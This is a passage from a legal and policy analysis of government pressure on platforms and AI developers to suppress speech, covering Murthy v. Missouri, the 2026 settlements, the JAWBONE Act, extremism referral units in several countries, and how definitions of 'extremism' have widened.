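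Attribution means determining who was behind a company's decision. This is separate from whether the official did anything wrong, since under the intent test even a failed threat is unlawful. But US federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. An official can therefore violate the First Amendment without anyone being able to sue.

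### Murthy v. Missouri

The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials, alleging that the officials had pressured platforms to suppress posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election. Three of the users were doctors who had questioned lockdowns and mandates. The others were Jim Hoft, owner of the news site The Gateway Pundit, and Jill Hines, who campaigned against mask and vaccine mandates in Louisiana.

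The plaintiffs had far more evidence than most people in their position will get, because the trial judge gave them extensive access to the government's communications. The record ran to more than 26,000 pages. In 2021, White House staff pressed Facebook for months about vaccine misinformation. One official, annoyed that Facebook had left a post up, wrote that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection". Another told the company that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". In public, the press secretary brought up antitrust enforcement, and President Biden said that platforms were "killing people".

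In July 2023 the district court found that officials at the White House, the Surgeon General's office, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and CISA had probably coerced the platforms, or encouraged them so strongly that the platforms' decisions counted as the government's. On appeal, the Fifth Circuit concluded that the White House, the Surgeon General's office and the FBI had probably coerced platforms, while the CDC and CISA had only "significantly encouraged" them. It narrowed the judge's order but did not limit it to the plaintiffs or their topics, reasoning that the officials' conduct affected every social media user.

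The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three, without deciding whether officials had coerced the platforms. Justice Barrett wrote that because the plaintiffs wanted an order about future conduct, they had to show a substantial risk that at least one of these officials would soon cause a platform to restrict at least one of them. Past restrictions mattered only as evidence of that risk. To use them as evidence, each plaintiff had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a particular topic before that platform suppressed the plaintiff's posts on it.

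Hardly any of the plaintiffs could show that the government was behind a company's decision. The doctors complained about Twitter and LinkedIn, but the pressure they cited concerned Facebook, and the record contained no evidence that the White House had contacted LinkedIn. Hoft blamed the FBI for Twitter's action against a post about Hunter Biden, but Twitter had applied its own rule against sharing intimate images without consent, and the post was by Hoft's brother. Barrett also found that the district judge had misread some of the evidence. The judge had described a "streamlined process for censorship requests", but this was a portal that Twitter mentioned after the White House asked it to remove an account impersonating Biden's granddaughter.

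Hines came closest to showing that the government was behind a platform's decision to restrict her. Facebook deleted one of her groups in July 2021, three months after a White House official suggested that it stop recommending groups with a history of vaccine misinformation. But Facebook had replied that it no longer recommended any health groups, and deleting a group is different from not recommending it. In May 2022 Facebook restricted her account over an article on heart inflammation in vaccinated teenagers. The CDC had warned Facebook about unsubstantiated side effects a year earlier, though apparently never about heart inflammation. Facebook had also begun limiting her pages in October 2020, before almost all of these contacts. Barrett was willing to assume that one or two of the restrictions might be linked to the government. But that was little evidence that the government would cause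 more of them, because the White House's messages had "slowed to a trickle" by the time Hines sued in August 2022.

The plaintiffs answered that Facebook was still enforcing rules it had adopted under pressure. Barrett accepted that this might be true but thought it didn't help them, because Facebook could keep the rules even if a court ordered the officials to stop.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two colleagues, thought Hines had proved enough. In his view, Facebook behaved like a subordinate. After Biden's "killing people" remark, it asked how it could "get back to a good place" with the White House, and within weeks it had tightened its rules again. Alito reasoned that because those rules govern every removal, a change made under pressure must have affected at least some of what happened to Hines. He compared this with a 2019 case in which New York had challenged a citizenship question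 on the census. The state had to show that the question would predictably discourage some households from responding, but not which ones. Barrett replied that the evidence in the census case tied the lower response rates to the question itself, whereas Facebook had restricted Hines before the White House got involved.

The two opinions also describe February 2021 differently. Barrett cited Facebook's expansion of its COVID-19 rules early that month as evidence that the company was acting independently. Alito cited a House committee report, according to which Facebook began removing posts about a laboratory leak that same month after "tense conversations with the new Administration". A Facebook executive later explained that "we were under pressure from the administration and others to do more", which leaves open how much of the pressure came from others.

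Barrett had good reason to demand proof before upholding an order that covered so many agencies and so much speech. But her test works much better when an official wants a particular post removed than when an official wants a rule changed. Alito warned that officials who read the decision alongside *Vullo* would learn that a coercive campaign may succeed if they run it "with enough sophistication". An official could do that fairly simply by asking for a different rule and then saying nothing more.

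### The 2026 settlements

The case went back to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana. Under President Trump, the government stopped defending what its predecessors had done, and on 23 March 2026 the parties signed a *Consent Decree*, a settlement that a court can enforce. It lasts ten years from the court's approval.

It bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA from threatening Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube with a legal, regulatory or economic penalty to make them remove or demote protected speech. The three also may not "unilaterally direct or veto" the platforms' moderation decisions. These limits protect only the plaintiffs' own accounts, meaning those of Hines, Hoft, one of the doctors, and officials and agencies of the two states. The other two doctors had left the case because they had joined the government. One of them, Jayanta Bhattacharya,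 had become director of the National Institutes of Health.

The agencies may still give platforms information to use as they wish and call a post wrong, provided that they make no threat. The settlement does not affect criminal investigations or national security work. The parties agreed that, except where its text explicitly provides otherwise, nobody should treat the settlement as evidence or an admission about what happened. If an agency breaks the terms, the plaintiffs must first give it fifteen business days to correct the violation. After that, the judge can order little more than the withdrawal of the offending statement.

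The choice of agencies is odd. The Fifth Circuit had found probable coercion by the White House and the FBI but not by the CDC or CISA, yet the CDC and CISA are bound and the other two are not.

Supporters present the decree as a free speech victory. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, which represented two of the plaintiffs, spoke of a "fatal blow" to the "censorship industrial complex", and Missouri's attorney general claimed that the decree acknowledged censorship by the Biden administration. Their enthusiasm is partly justified, because the plaintiffs won an enforceable promise that should outlast the administration that made it. The government also agreed that, if the plaintiffs claim legal fees, it will not dispute that they prevailed.

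DiResta (2026) takes the opposing view in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*. She argues that a settlement normally reflects a bargain between opponents, but here the government wanted to lose, because both sides wished to put the same story about the Biden years into an official document. She also argues that the passage Missouri's attorney general relied on only recounts the plaintiffs' allegations, and the text supports this narrow reading. But she overstates the Supreme Court's ruling when she writes that it found the plaintiffs unable to show that these agencies had ever sought to coerce platforms. The Court found that the plaintiffs could not connect their own injuries to the agencies. Whether officials coerced Facebook in 2021 remains undecided, and the settlement is not evidence either way.

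A second settlement followed in April. The Daily Wire and The Federalist, two conservative outlets, had joined Texas in suing the State Department over its Global Engagement Center, an office set up to counter foreign propaganda. The center had supported two firms, NewsGuard and the Global Disinformation Index, which also rated news sites. Both had rated the outlets unreliable, which the outlets said cost them advertising. NewsGuard said it had used no State Department money to rate American outlets. The plaintiffs argued that supporting one part of a firm's work made the government responsible for the rest.

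No court ruled on that theory. As DiResta describes the decree, it bars the State Department until January 2036 from funding, promoting or helping to develop tools meant to suppress, downgrade or fact-check Americans' protected speech, though work on foreign threats may continue. The decree is more relevant to AI than the *Murthy* settlement, because governments also fund software that detects extremist content. If a developer built such software into its chatbot and the chatbot then refused to write lawful essays, the users it refused would have to trace the same long chain of causes from a government grant to their injury.

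### Why a model is harder still

Hines at least knew what Facebook had done to her, and roughly when. A student whose chatbot refuses to defend the ANC's turn to armed struggle can't tell whether the refusal came from a government request or an ordinary filter. A new version of a model can include many changes to its filters, its training data and the instructions for the people who grade its answers, and developers don't publish a list of them.

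The student also can't show what the model would otherwise have written. Models vary their answers, so the same request might succeed on a second attempt under the same policy.

Evidence of a change could be better for an AI model than for Facebook. Nobody can rerun Facebook as it was in October 2020, but a developer that has kept an old version of its model can give the old and new versions the same request several hundred times each. If the old version wrote the essay in 95 per cent of attempts and the new one did so in 5 per cent, the difference would answer Barrett's objection that the company had been restricting such speech all along. It would not show why the developer made the change. To show that, the student would need the developer's internal messages and the official's, and would have to persuade a judge to order their release before knowing whether they exist.

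Winning in court might not get the model to write the essay again either. Under the reasoning in *Murthy*, a court could forbid the official from making further threats, but the developer could still leave its model unchanged, which is easier because retraining costs money. Later versions may also refuse if the developer reuses the same grading instructions.

### Who could sue

The developer has the best claim because it received the threat, knows why it changed the model, and can point to its own costs. It is also the least likely to complain, since it still has to deal with the same government.

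Users could sue as listeners. The *Murthy* plaintiffs tried this, claiming a right to read what other people would have posted, and the Supreme Court called the theory "startlingly broad". A listener needs a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". Barrett's examples were professors who had invited a particular foreign scholar to a conference, and patients who wanted to know the prices of prescription drugs. A student who asked a model for a particular essay and was refused looks more like the patients than like someone who merely reads social media. The student might also claim to be the speaker, using the model as a writing tool. Either claim could establish an injury if courts treat model output as speech, which *Garcia* left unsettled, but the student would still have to show that an official caused the injury.

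Another possible plaintiff is an author whose views the model no longer presents, such as a historian whose book defending the ANC's decision a popular chatbot won't summarise. The author need not have received the threat, since the publishers in *Bantam Books* sued successfully although the Rhode Island commission had written only to distributors. But the commission had listed those publishers' titles. The historian has a similar case if an official names the book to the developer. The case is weaker if the official complains about "pro-violence content" in general, because the historian is then one of thousands of authors with a small and uncertain loss, and the book is still on sale.

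### The JAWBONE Act

In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced S. 4749, a bill to make such suits easier. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Commerce Committee's *The JAWBONE Act*, lists three obstacles. Plaintiffs must prove that the government caused the suppression, but companies are reluctant to accuse it. Plaintiffs can't obtain damages, so a case may fail once the official leaves office. Officials also communicate with companies in secret.

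The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), as Cruz and Wyden introduced it, would bar federal agencies and employees from coercing, or trying to coerce, a broadcaster, an online platform or a provider of an AI system into taking a "content action" against protected speech. Coercion would include merely implying that something unfavourable might happen. A judge would consider the official's tone and regulatory power, as in *Kennedy v. Warren*, and also whether the message was private, whether it carried a disclaimer, and whether it led the company to act against its own policies. Ordinary persuasion would stay lawful, whereas an earlier bill by Senator Rand Paul would have prohibited even asking a provider to censor speech, according to Roll Call's *bipartisan bill targets government censorship threats* (2026).

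Since an attempt is enough, the plaintiff could prove a violation without showing that the threat worked. This helps developers most. Standing comes from the Constitution and Congress can't waive it, although Cruz has argued that the bill would give standing to people who believe officials harmed their speech. A failed threat does not injure a user if their chatbot never changed, and if it did change, the user would still have to link the change to the official. The bill would give some help with this by letting the judge allow thirty days of limited discovery, and then up to thirty more, if the government asks for a dismissal.

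Damages would make a larger difference. Much of *Murthy* depended on whether the plaintiffs faced future harm, and Barrett noted that if they had sought compensation, tracing their past injuries would be "the whole ball game". Hines might have had a chance with a damages claim. The student loses almost nothing from one refused essay, but the bill would also cover legal fees, and hardly anyone would bring such a case without that. The bill would also let state attorneys general sue for their residents. Courts may not allow this, because the Supreme Court repeated in *Murthy* that states lack standing to sue the federal government on their citizens' behalf.

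To deal with secrecy, the bill would require agencies to report their written and spoken communications with these companies about expression to a central portal at least every 120 days. The White House's science office would publish a summary of each communication and identify any stated or implied request for a content action. It could redact information exempt under freedom of information law, but the leaders of two congressional committees would see the full record. Companies could file complaints through the same portal, and inspectors general would audit the agencies every two years.

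For online platforms, the definition of a content action includes changing a moderation policy, but for AI systems it does not mention policies. It covers only adding, altering or removing information that the AI system generates, and limiting how certain people interact with the system. A judge could reasonably decide that an official who demands a stricter classifier is trying to alter what the system generates. But government lawyers would point out that Congress included policies for platforms and not for AI. The portal's rules do cover communications about an AI provider's standards and policies, so an official might have to report a demand that nobody could sue over.

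As introduced, the bill exempts lawful investigations and enforcement that respect the First Amendment, threats of action that a warrant authorises, and instructions about an agency's own use of a system. An agency could therefore specify how the chatbot it buys should behave, but the exception would not cover demands about the version the public uses. The bill has no general exception for national security, so a counterterrorism official without an investigation under way would have to rely on persuasion, as most officials should anyway. But the portal excludes classified material and communications that fall under the exceptions. Requests about terrorism are probably among the most likely to be excluded, so the public record could be least complete on that subject.

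Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objects to including AI in the bill. In Roll Call's *Push to restrict 'jawboning' advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026), she gives the example of an Energy Department employee who asks a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. No federal statute sets standards for AI models, so Cantwell fears that the enforcement exception would not apply and the employee could face a lawsuit. Cruz disagreed. On the text as introduced, Cantwell's example is weak, because a request is not coercion and the bill protects only lawful speech. But her underlying worry is reasonable. An official's honest belief that the speech was unprotected would be no defence, and even judges find it hard to draw the line between advocating violence and inciting it. An employee who guessed wrong would usually pay nothing, since the government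 would cover any award unless the employee had acted wilfully and wantonly, but some employees would probably still stop contacting companies.

The committee narrowed the enforcement exception to federal law, then approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September 2026, with three Democrats joining the Republicans. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026) urged the Senate to pass it quickly. Techdirt's *Wyden And Cruz Team Up On A Bill To Stop Government Jawboning* (2026) called some of the bill's premises "silly and nonsensical" but its text "not bad". The bill was apparently still awaiting a full Senate vote in early December. Cruz has promised to keep working with Cantwell on how it applies to AI.

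He also promised to bring forward a companion bill by Senator Eric Schmitt, who had started the *Murthy* case as Missouri's attorney general. Under the bill, a platform would lose its protection from liability for users' posts if it made content decisions because of government communications, other than those for legitimate law enforcement or national security purposes. That could make it harder to prove that the government was behind a decision, because a company that admitted giving in would give its opponents a reason to sue it.

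The JAWBONE Act would bind only the federal government, so it would not have covered the Rhode Island commission or Maria Vullo. It probably does not cover members of Congress either. Another danger, easy to imagine after the *Murthy* settlement, is that a new administration could agree with friendly plaintiffs that its predecessor had censored them, and pay them damages from public funds. Cantwell proposed that a judge should first have to find that any such consent decree is in the public interest. Her amendment, which would also have removed the portal and the references to communications with AI providers, failed by 15 votes to 13.

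## Voluntary referrals: asking companies to apply their own rules

Most of the American cases concern officials who temporarily pressured a company. Elsewhere, police and prosecutors have set up permanent offices that ask companies to remove extremist content, and some of these offices publish how often the companies agree. These requests, called referrals, ask a company to review content under its own rules, without a legal order.

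Suppose a police officer finds a video praising an ISIS attack and decides that it probably breaks a terrorism law. The officer sends the platform a link with a short explanation and asks it to check the video against its terms of service, which often forbid more than the criminal law does. The officer doesn't order the platform to remove the video, and a moderator decides whether to delete it. The person who posted it may get a standard message about the platform's rules that need not mention the police. No judge sees the video, and the state has made no formal decision that anyone could appeal.

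### The British and European units

Britain created the first of these offices, the Counter-Terrorism Internet Referral Unit, in 2010. The Metropolitan Police runs the unit, which looks for content that breaches a platform's terms and asks the platform to remove it voluntarily, according to Open Rights Group's *Counter-Terrorism Internet Referral Unit*. Counter Terrorism Policing's *Together, We're Tackling Online Terrorism* credits the unit with getting 310,000 pieces of material removed since 2010. The unit's officers first assess whether the material breaks the law, so the police make a legal judgment even though the platform decides under its own terms.

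The public can see very few of these requests. Some companies send the takedown notices they receive to Lumen, a public database. Open Rights Group's *Counter-Terrorism Internet Referral Unit/Lumen reports* found about 19 notices there from the British unit. The group also says that companies' transparency reports are unlikely to show these requests clearly, because the companies presumably record the removals as enforcement of their terms.

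Europol, the EU's police agency, opened a similar unit in July 2015. By October 2016 it had requested 15,421 removals, and platforms had removed 88.9 per cent of the content, according to an analysis by Kilian Vieth for the civil liberties group Statewatch (2017). Vieth was more interested in the cases where a company disagreed with Europol, because they could show what criteria each was using, but Europol did not publish them.

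Europol's *2023 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2025) explains that each referral contains a link and an expert's reasons for thinking that the content amounts to a terrorist offence under EU law, and that referrals "are not enforceable acts". The unit judged 16,082 items on 133 platforms suitable for referral in 2023, but the report gives no removal rate. Europol did publish a removal rate for a campaign against terrorist audio in March 2026. TechNadu's *Over 1,100 Hours of Terrorist Audio Propaganda Found in 17,000 URLs* reports that the campaign identified 17,298 links on 40 platforms, and that the companies had removed 77 per cent of them when Europol announced the results.

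### Drill music and the Metropolitan Police

Because the terrorism units publish totals but not the posts, outsiders can't tell how much of the content was lawful. The best-documented example of referrals against lawful speech involves drill, a style of rap whose lyrics often describe street violence. These requests came from the Metropolitan Police's work on gangs, not its counterterrorism unit, but the method was the same.

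In January 2022 the force asked Meta to review all content containing "Secrets Not Safe", a track by the London rapper Chinx (OS). The police did not allege that the track was illegal. They gave Meta background on gang violence and warned that the song could lead to retaliation. Meta's specialists thought it contained a veiled threat, and the company removed 52 posts that included it. Meta's automated systems then removed the content another 112 times.

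The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, overturned the removal in November 2022, finding that Meta did not have enough evidence of a credible threat. The Board heard the case only because Meta referred it. The person who posted the clip on Instagram could not appeal to the Board, because Meta's rules at the time excluded decisions made by its specialist teams.

The Board also obtained figures from the police through a freedom of information request. In the year to May 2022, the force made 286 requests to social media and streaming companies about musical content, all of them concerning drill. The companies removed content in response to 255. Meta removed content in 14 of the 21 cases it received, while the other companies complied about 91 per cent of the time. Companies can therefore refuse, as Meta sometimes did. Nobody independent has checked the other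 removals, though one overturned decision does not show that they were wrong.

### Adalah and the Israeli Cyber Department

The most important court test of referrals is the Supreme Court of Israel's April 2021 decision in *Adalah Legal Center for Arab Minority Rights in Israel v. State Attorney's Office*. Israel's state prosecution service set up a Cyber Department in 2015. A 2017 law lets the department ask a judge to order the removal of certain content, including terrorist organisations' online activity, but does not cover incitement in general. Officials had sought broader legislation, but the bills failed. The department sent referrals for everything else, and often sent them before going to court.

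It reported 2,241 items in 2016 and 19,606 in 2019. The true number of posts may be higher, because one report can contain many links. Platforms removed 76.5 per cent of the items reported in 2016 and about 90 per cent of those reported in 2019. About 99 per cent of the reports in 2018 concerned terrorism or incitement, and 87 per cent went to Facebook.

An internal procedure set three conditions for a referral: the content had to look like a crime under Israeli law, it had to break the platform's terms, and there had to be some further reason to act, such as its potential to spread. The department also had to weigh freedom of expression against the harm, and its staff were never to demand a removal. At least on paper, these conditions were stricter than those the Metropolitan Police applied to drill music, but the department had not published them.

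Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, and the Association for Civil Rights in Israel asked the court to stop the referrals. They argued that the department was exercising state power without a statute and deciding without a trial which speech was criminal. The state replied that the programme was entirely voluntary and involved no governmental power, because the platforms made every decision.

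The court rejected that reply. Justice Hanan Melcer wrote that a request from the state cannot be compared with one from a private person. The state deals with the platforms repeatedly and can regulate them if they refuse too often, a threat Melcer called the "sword of coercive regulation". In a 1951 case, an Education Ministry official had "requested" that a school not employ a teacher whose political activity Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion opposed, and the court had treated the request as practically an order. The head of the Cyber Department had made a similar point in an academic article, writing that the platforms' fear of new legislation encouraged them to cooperate, which "somewhat undermines the voluntary basis" of the arrangement.

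The department therefore needed legal authority, and the court found it in a clause of Israel's constitutional law that lets the government do anything the law does not assign to another body. The government can't use this residual power to infringe basic rights, but Melcer concluded that nobody had proved an infringement. The platforms were powerful multinationals that appeared to decide for themselves, and the petitioners had not brought them into the case or produced any lawful post that the department had got removed. Melcer added that some of the posts might have come from bots, which have no rights, or from people abroad.

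The department won, but Melcer thought it was acting within the law, "at times just barely". He recommended that the department publish its procedure and keep better records, and that the government consider legislation and outside oversight. Chief Justice Esther Hayut agreed that the referrals were governmental acts, but would have dismissed the petition without ruling on rights because so many facts were missing.

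Shadmy and Shany (2021) called the decision "significant yet deeply flawed". Its weakest point is the evidence it demanded. The department apparently kept no database of the posts it had flagged. The petitioners complained in Adalah's *Israeli Supreme Court green lights Israel's 'Cyber Unit'* that users could not defend themselves or learn that the state was involved. A user whose lawful post was removed would have had little reason to contact Adalah, and Adalah had no way to look up the post. The court was right that the petition lacked facts, but the department was responsible for much of what was missing.

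The court's reasoning also contains a tension. It called the referrals governmental because they might influence the platforms, then found no infringement because the platforms appeared independent. Both could be true if the influence was slight. But the court admitted that it had no information on the extent of that influence, and resolved the doubt in the state's favour.

### India's Sahyog portal

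Indian officials send takedown notices to online companies through a government portal called *Sahyog*, which means "cooperation" in Hindi. A company may refuse to act on a notice, but it can then lose its protection under section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which normally exempts platforms from liability for what their users post.

Section 69A of the same act also gives the Indian government a formal blocking power, with procedural safeguards. X Corp, which runs X (formerly Twitter), sued the government, arguing that officials were using the portal to avoid those safeguards. In September 2025 a Karnataka High Court judge dismissed the case. Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground* quotes the judge as writing that social media could not be left in a state of "anarchic freedom". According to the law firm AMLEGALS, the judge called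 the portal "an instrument of public good" and held that X itself, as a foreign company, could not claim the constitutional right to free speech.

In its appeal, X told the court it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 government removal requests it received in the first half of 2025, according to BOOM's *X Corp Appeals Karnataka HC Again, Cites 91% Compliance Rate*. X cited this to show that it respects Indian law, but it also shows how rarely a company refuses such requests, even when it is suing the government over them.

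No final ruling is in sight. On 22 July 2026 India's Supreme Court paused X's appeal and three related cases while it considered the government's request that it hear them itself, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. In September the Bombay High Court indefinitely adjourned one of the paused cases, brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra (Benwal, 2026, *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra*).

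The portal is still operating, and joining it has become less voluntary. In August X asked the Gujarat High Court to modify a direction that it connect to the portal, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). The same month, Singh's *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* described how platforms were restricting posts by journalists, activists and political parties after notices under section 79. In October the Supreme Court, discussing child abuse material, said it expected "much more" of the portal than it can do now, according to Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026). That remark doesn't decide whether the portal is constitutional, but it suggests the court also sees the portal as something to build on.

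### Legal orders in the European Union

The EU has added a legal route. Under its Terrorist Content Online Regulation, which has applied since June 2022, authorities can order a company to remove terrorist content within one hour. The issuing authority must give reasons and explain how to challenge the order, and both the company and the person who posted the content can go to court. The regulation defines terrorist content by reference to criminal offences and exempts material published for journalism, research, education or art. A company that systematically ignores orders can be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

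A removal order is more coercive than a referral, but much easier to check. Authorities had issued 349 orders by the end of 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online, Member States have issued 349 removal orders*. The European Commission wrote in its first report on the regulation, from February 2024, that it knew of no challenges to them (EU Monitor carries the text). The authorities may have chosen clear cases, or the people affected may not have thought a lawsuit worthwhile.

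Companies must also handle complaints, which provide some information about mistakes. In Germany, hosting services removed 16,771 pieces of content in 2024 after measures under the regulation, according to heise online's *Combating terrorism*. Users complained 141 times, and 20 of those complaints, about one in seven, got the content restored, though this was a tiny share of all removals. Europol publishes no comparable figure for its referrals.

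Formal orders have not replaced referrals. Europol says voluntary referrals "will continue" and describes the orders as additional tools. In July 2023 it launched PERCI, a system that national authorities use to send both. Europol counted 329 orders and 35,164 referrals sent through PERCI that year, about 107 referrals per order. The Commission's report gives a lower figure of at least 14,615 referrals for the same period, and it is unclear why the two differ. Even on that figure, authorities sent more than forty referrals per order.

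New Zealand's government shows a similar preference. It issued 38 formal takedown notices for extremist content in 2024 and also made informal requests, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *Referrals of terrorist and violent extremist content increased by 10 percent* (2025). Officials will mostly send an email rather than issue an order, because an email usually works and doesn't need a legal justification.

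### Whether a company's consent can replace a law

Human rights law requires a state restriction on speech to have a basis in public and precise law. A company's terms of service do not meet this requirement. The company writes them, can change them overnight, and may forbid speech that a parliament could not lawfully ban. If a referral counts as a state restriction, the state cannot meet the requirement by citing the platform's rules.

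Defenders therefore have to argue that a referral restricts nothing. Anybody can report a post to Facebook, and it would be strange if police officers were the only people who could not. The platform still decides whether to remove the post. If it would have removed the post anyway, the police have only saved it some time.

That argument works for a single tip to a company with nothing to fear from the sender, but less well for a permanent programme that sends thousands of notices a year. The Israeli department had "reliable reporter" status with several platforms, so they reviewed its reports before other people's. The state insisted that this affected only the speed of the review. That may be true, but a removal rate of 90 per cent is equally consistent with officials choosing their targets carefully and with moderators deferring to them. Someone could test this by reporting similar posts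 from ordinary accounts and comparing the results, but none of the units has published such a test.

A notice can also have legal consequences that the sender doesn't mention. In much of Europe, as in India, a platform that knows about illegal content and leaves it up can become liable for it. Melon Farmers, a British website critical of censorship, argues that a detailed police notice therefore has legal effect even if the police call it voluntary. The site is not a legal authority, but its argument is sound when the content is illegal. If the content may be lawful, the platform has to guess, and it has little to gain from leaving the content up.

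The practical case for referrals is stronger than the legal one. People who post terrorist propaganda are often anonymous or abroad, so prosecuting them may be impossible. Israel's government told the court that without referrals the posters would go unpunished and the posts would stay online. A referral is also fast, and the person who wrote the post is much better off losing it than facing a criminal trial. But the EU's one-hour orders show that a legal procedure can be fast too, and a person who avoids a trial also loses the chance to show that the post was lawful. That loss matters a good deal if the post is a rap track or a speech about the occupation of the West Bank, though hardly at all if it is an ISIS execution video.

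Some referral units do have a statutory basis. Europol's founding regulation expressly lets it make referrals, and French law authorises a police office to request the removal of content that amounts to certain crimes, as the Israeli government pointed out in *Adalah*. This is better than relying on residual power, because a legislature has at least approved the practice. But users cannot tell from a law on who may send referrals which posts will be removed if the company judges them by its own terms. French law gives them a better idea, because it ties requests to specific offences.

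So the voluntary nature of a referral does not make up for the lack of a legal basis. At most, it shows that no legal basis was needed because the company decided for itself. Usually only the state and the company could prove this, so the state should have to keep records that let a court check.

### Referrals and AI models

No referral unit is publicly known to send AI developers notices about what their models write. Europol's process starts with a link to content already online, and an answer in a private chat has no public link. Once someone publishes AI-generated propaganda, Europol can refer it like any other post.

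A unit could easily adapt the method by sending a developer a list of prompts with the model's answers and asking whether the answers comply with the developer's usage policy. Developers' rules are broad enough for this to work. An officer who disliked the student's essay in defence of the ANC could cite a rule against content that "endorses" agendas that promote violence, without claiming that the essay was illegal.

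The effects would be harder to contain than those of removing a post. Meta could restore a drill clip when the Oversight Board told it to, but a developer that accepted a referral would probably adjust a filter or retrain the model, which could change the answers many users get without their being told. The EU's removal orders are poorly suited to chatbot answers, so European police who wanted to change those answers would probably have to rely on a referral.

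## How the meaning of "extremism" widens

Politicians have redefined "extremism" several times, and courts seldom have to apply the term. If an officer complains to an AI developer about "extremist content" and the developer agrees to keep it out of its model's answers, the developer has to decide whose definition to use, and whether to follow that officer's government when the definition changes.

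### Terrorism, violent extremism and extremism

Many countries define terrorism in a statute, usually by describing acts. The Divisional Court explained in *R (Huda Ammori) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) that Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 covers the use or threat of serious violence against a person or serious damage to property. The person must intend to influence the government or intimidate the public, and must act to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The American federal definition of domestic terrorism is narrower because it covers only crimes dangerous to human life. Someone who breaks into an empty arms factory at night and wrecks the machinery for a political cause may therefore be a terrorist under British law, but probably not under the American definition.

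"Violent extremism" is a policy term that usually covers people who promote or support violence for an ideology as well as those who commit it. The United Nations' 2015 plan of action on violent extremism leaves each state to define the term.

"Extremism" on its own refers to views or aims and need not involve violence. No British statute defines it. Russian law does, but so broadly that the definition protects hardly anyone. It does not require violence, and in 2017 the Russian Supreme Court relied on it to ban the Jehovah's Witnesses.

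British governments have written definitions for their own policies instead. In 2011 the Conservative-led coalition defined extremism as vocal or active opposition to "fundamental British values". A Conservative government adjusted the wording in 2015. *Protecting charities from abuse for extremist purposes*, by the law firm Withers (2024), quotes the later version, which lists those values as democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and respect and tolerance for different faiths. The 2015 version also counted calls for the death of British soldiers as extremist.

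In 2015, and again in 2016, the same government promised a bill that would have let courts restrict extremists who had committed no crime. Parliament's human rights committee complained that ministers could not say precisely enough who counted as an extremist, and the government never introduced the bill. A strategy paper can use a vague definition because nobody can breach it, but a judge who makes an order against someone has to know what the order forbids.

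In March 2024 Michael Gove, another Conservative minister, announced a new definition of extremism. It covers promoting any ideology that rests on "violence, hatred or intolerance" and seeks to destroy other people's fundamental rights, to undermine or replace Britain's parliamentary democracy, or to intentionally create "a permissive environment" in which others can do either. The definition did not create a crime, but groups that meet it cannot receive government funding, according to JURIST's *UK government releases new definition of 'extremism'* (2024).

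The UK government's *New definition of extremism* (2024) calls the new wording "narrow and sharper". This is partly right, since vocal opposition to democracy no longer counts as extremism by itself. But Humanists UK's *Extremists 'negate the fundamental rights and freedoms of others'* (2024) welcomed parts of the definition and found others "broad, vague, and potentially arbitrary". Lowe writes in *New UK Definition of Extremism* that it appears to cover groups people would not normally consider extremist. The Conversation's *Michael Gove's extremism definition* predicted that the new definition would be as contentious as the old one.

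Suppose a preacher tells his congregation that voting is a sin and that violence is a worse sin. He is not a terrorist or a violent extremist, but he is an extremist under the 2011 definition because he vocally opposes democracy. Under the 2024 definition, officials have to decide whether his beliefs are based on "intolerance" and whether he aims to undermine parliamentary democracy or only to avoid taking part in it. A competent lawyer could argue either side. A community centre that rents him a hall might be creating a permissive environment, although the word "intentionally" should protect a centre that is only interested in the rental income.

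### Four routes of definitional creep

Definitional creep is the gradual widening of a category such as "extremism" to cover speech and people outside its original purpose. It doesn't require a change of wording, because officials can apply the same words to more people. There are four main routes:

- From acts to beliefs. Officials start with people who commit attacks, notice which opinions those people share, and begin to treat the opinions as warning signs.
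- From members to sympathisers. Measures against a violent group's members spread to people who praise it, give it money or argue that it has a point.
- From violence to other harms. Property damage, disorder, misogyny or a taste for gory videos joins a category that began with killing.
- From a state list into private rules. A company, charity or university adopts a government's label and applies it where the government's own law does not reach.

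A list of banned extremist groups can grow without the meaning of "extremism" widening. When a government bans a newly founded group of bombers, the list gets longer, but the government is still using the category for its original purpose.

### Beliefs as warning signs in the United States

In January 2023, when Joe Biden was president, analysts at the FBI's office in Richmond, Virginia, wrote an internal memo on what they called radical-traditionalist Catholics. The memo grew out of an investigation into one man with neo-Nazi views who had attended a traditionalist church. The analysts suggested developing sources in such congregations to watch for violent racists. They took the category partly from a list of hate groups published by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a private civil rights organisation.

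A former agent made the memo public that February, and the FBI withdrew it at once. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2024 that the FBI's own review had found no malicious intent, but too little evidence of a link between violent racists and this kind of Catholicism. The analysts did distinguish radicals from Catholics who simply prefer the Latin Mass, but an informant in a church would have had to report on both groups to tell them apart.

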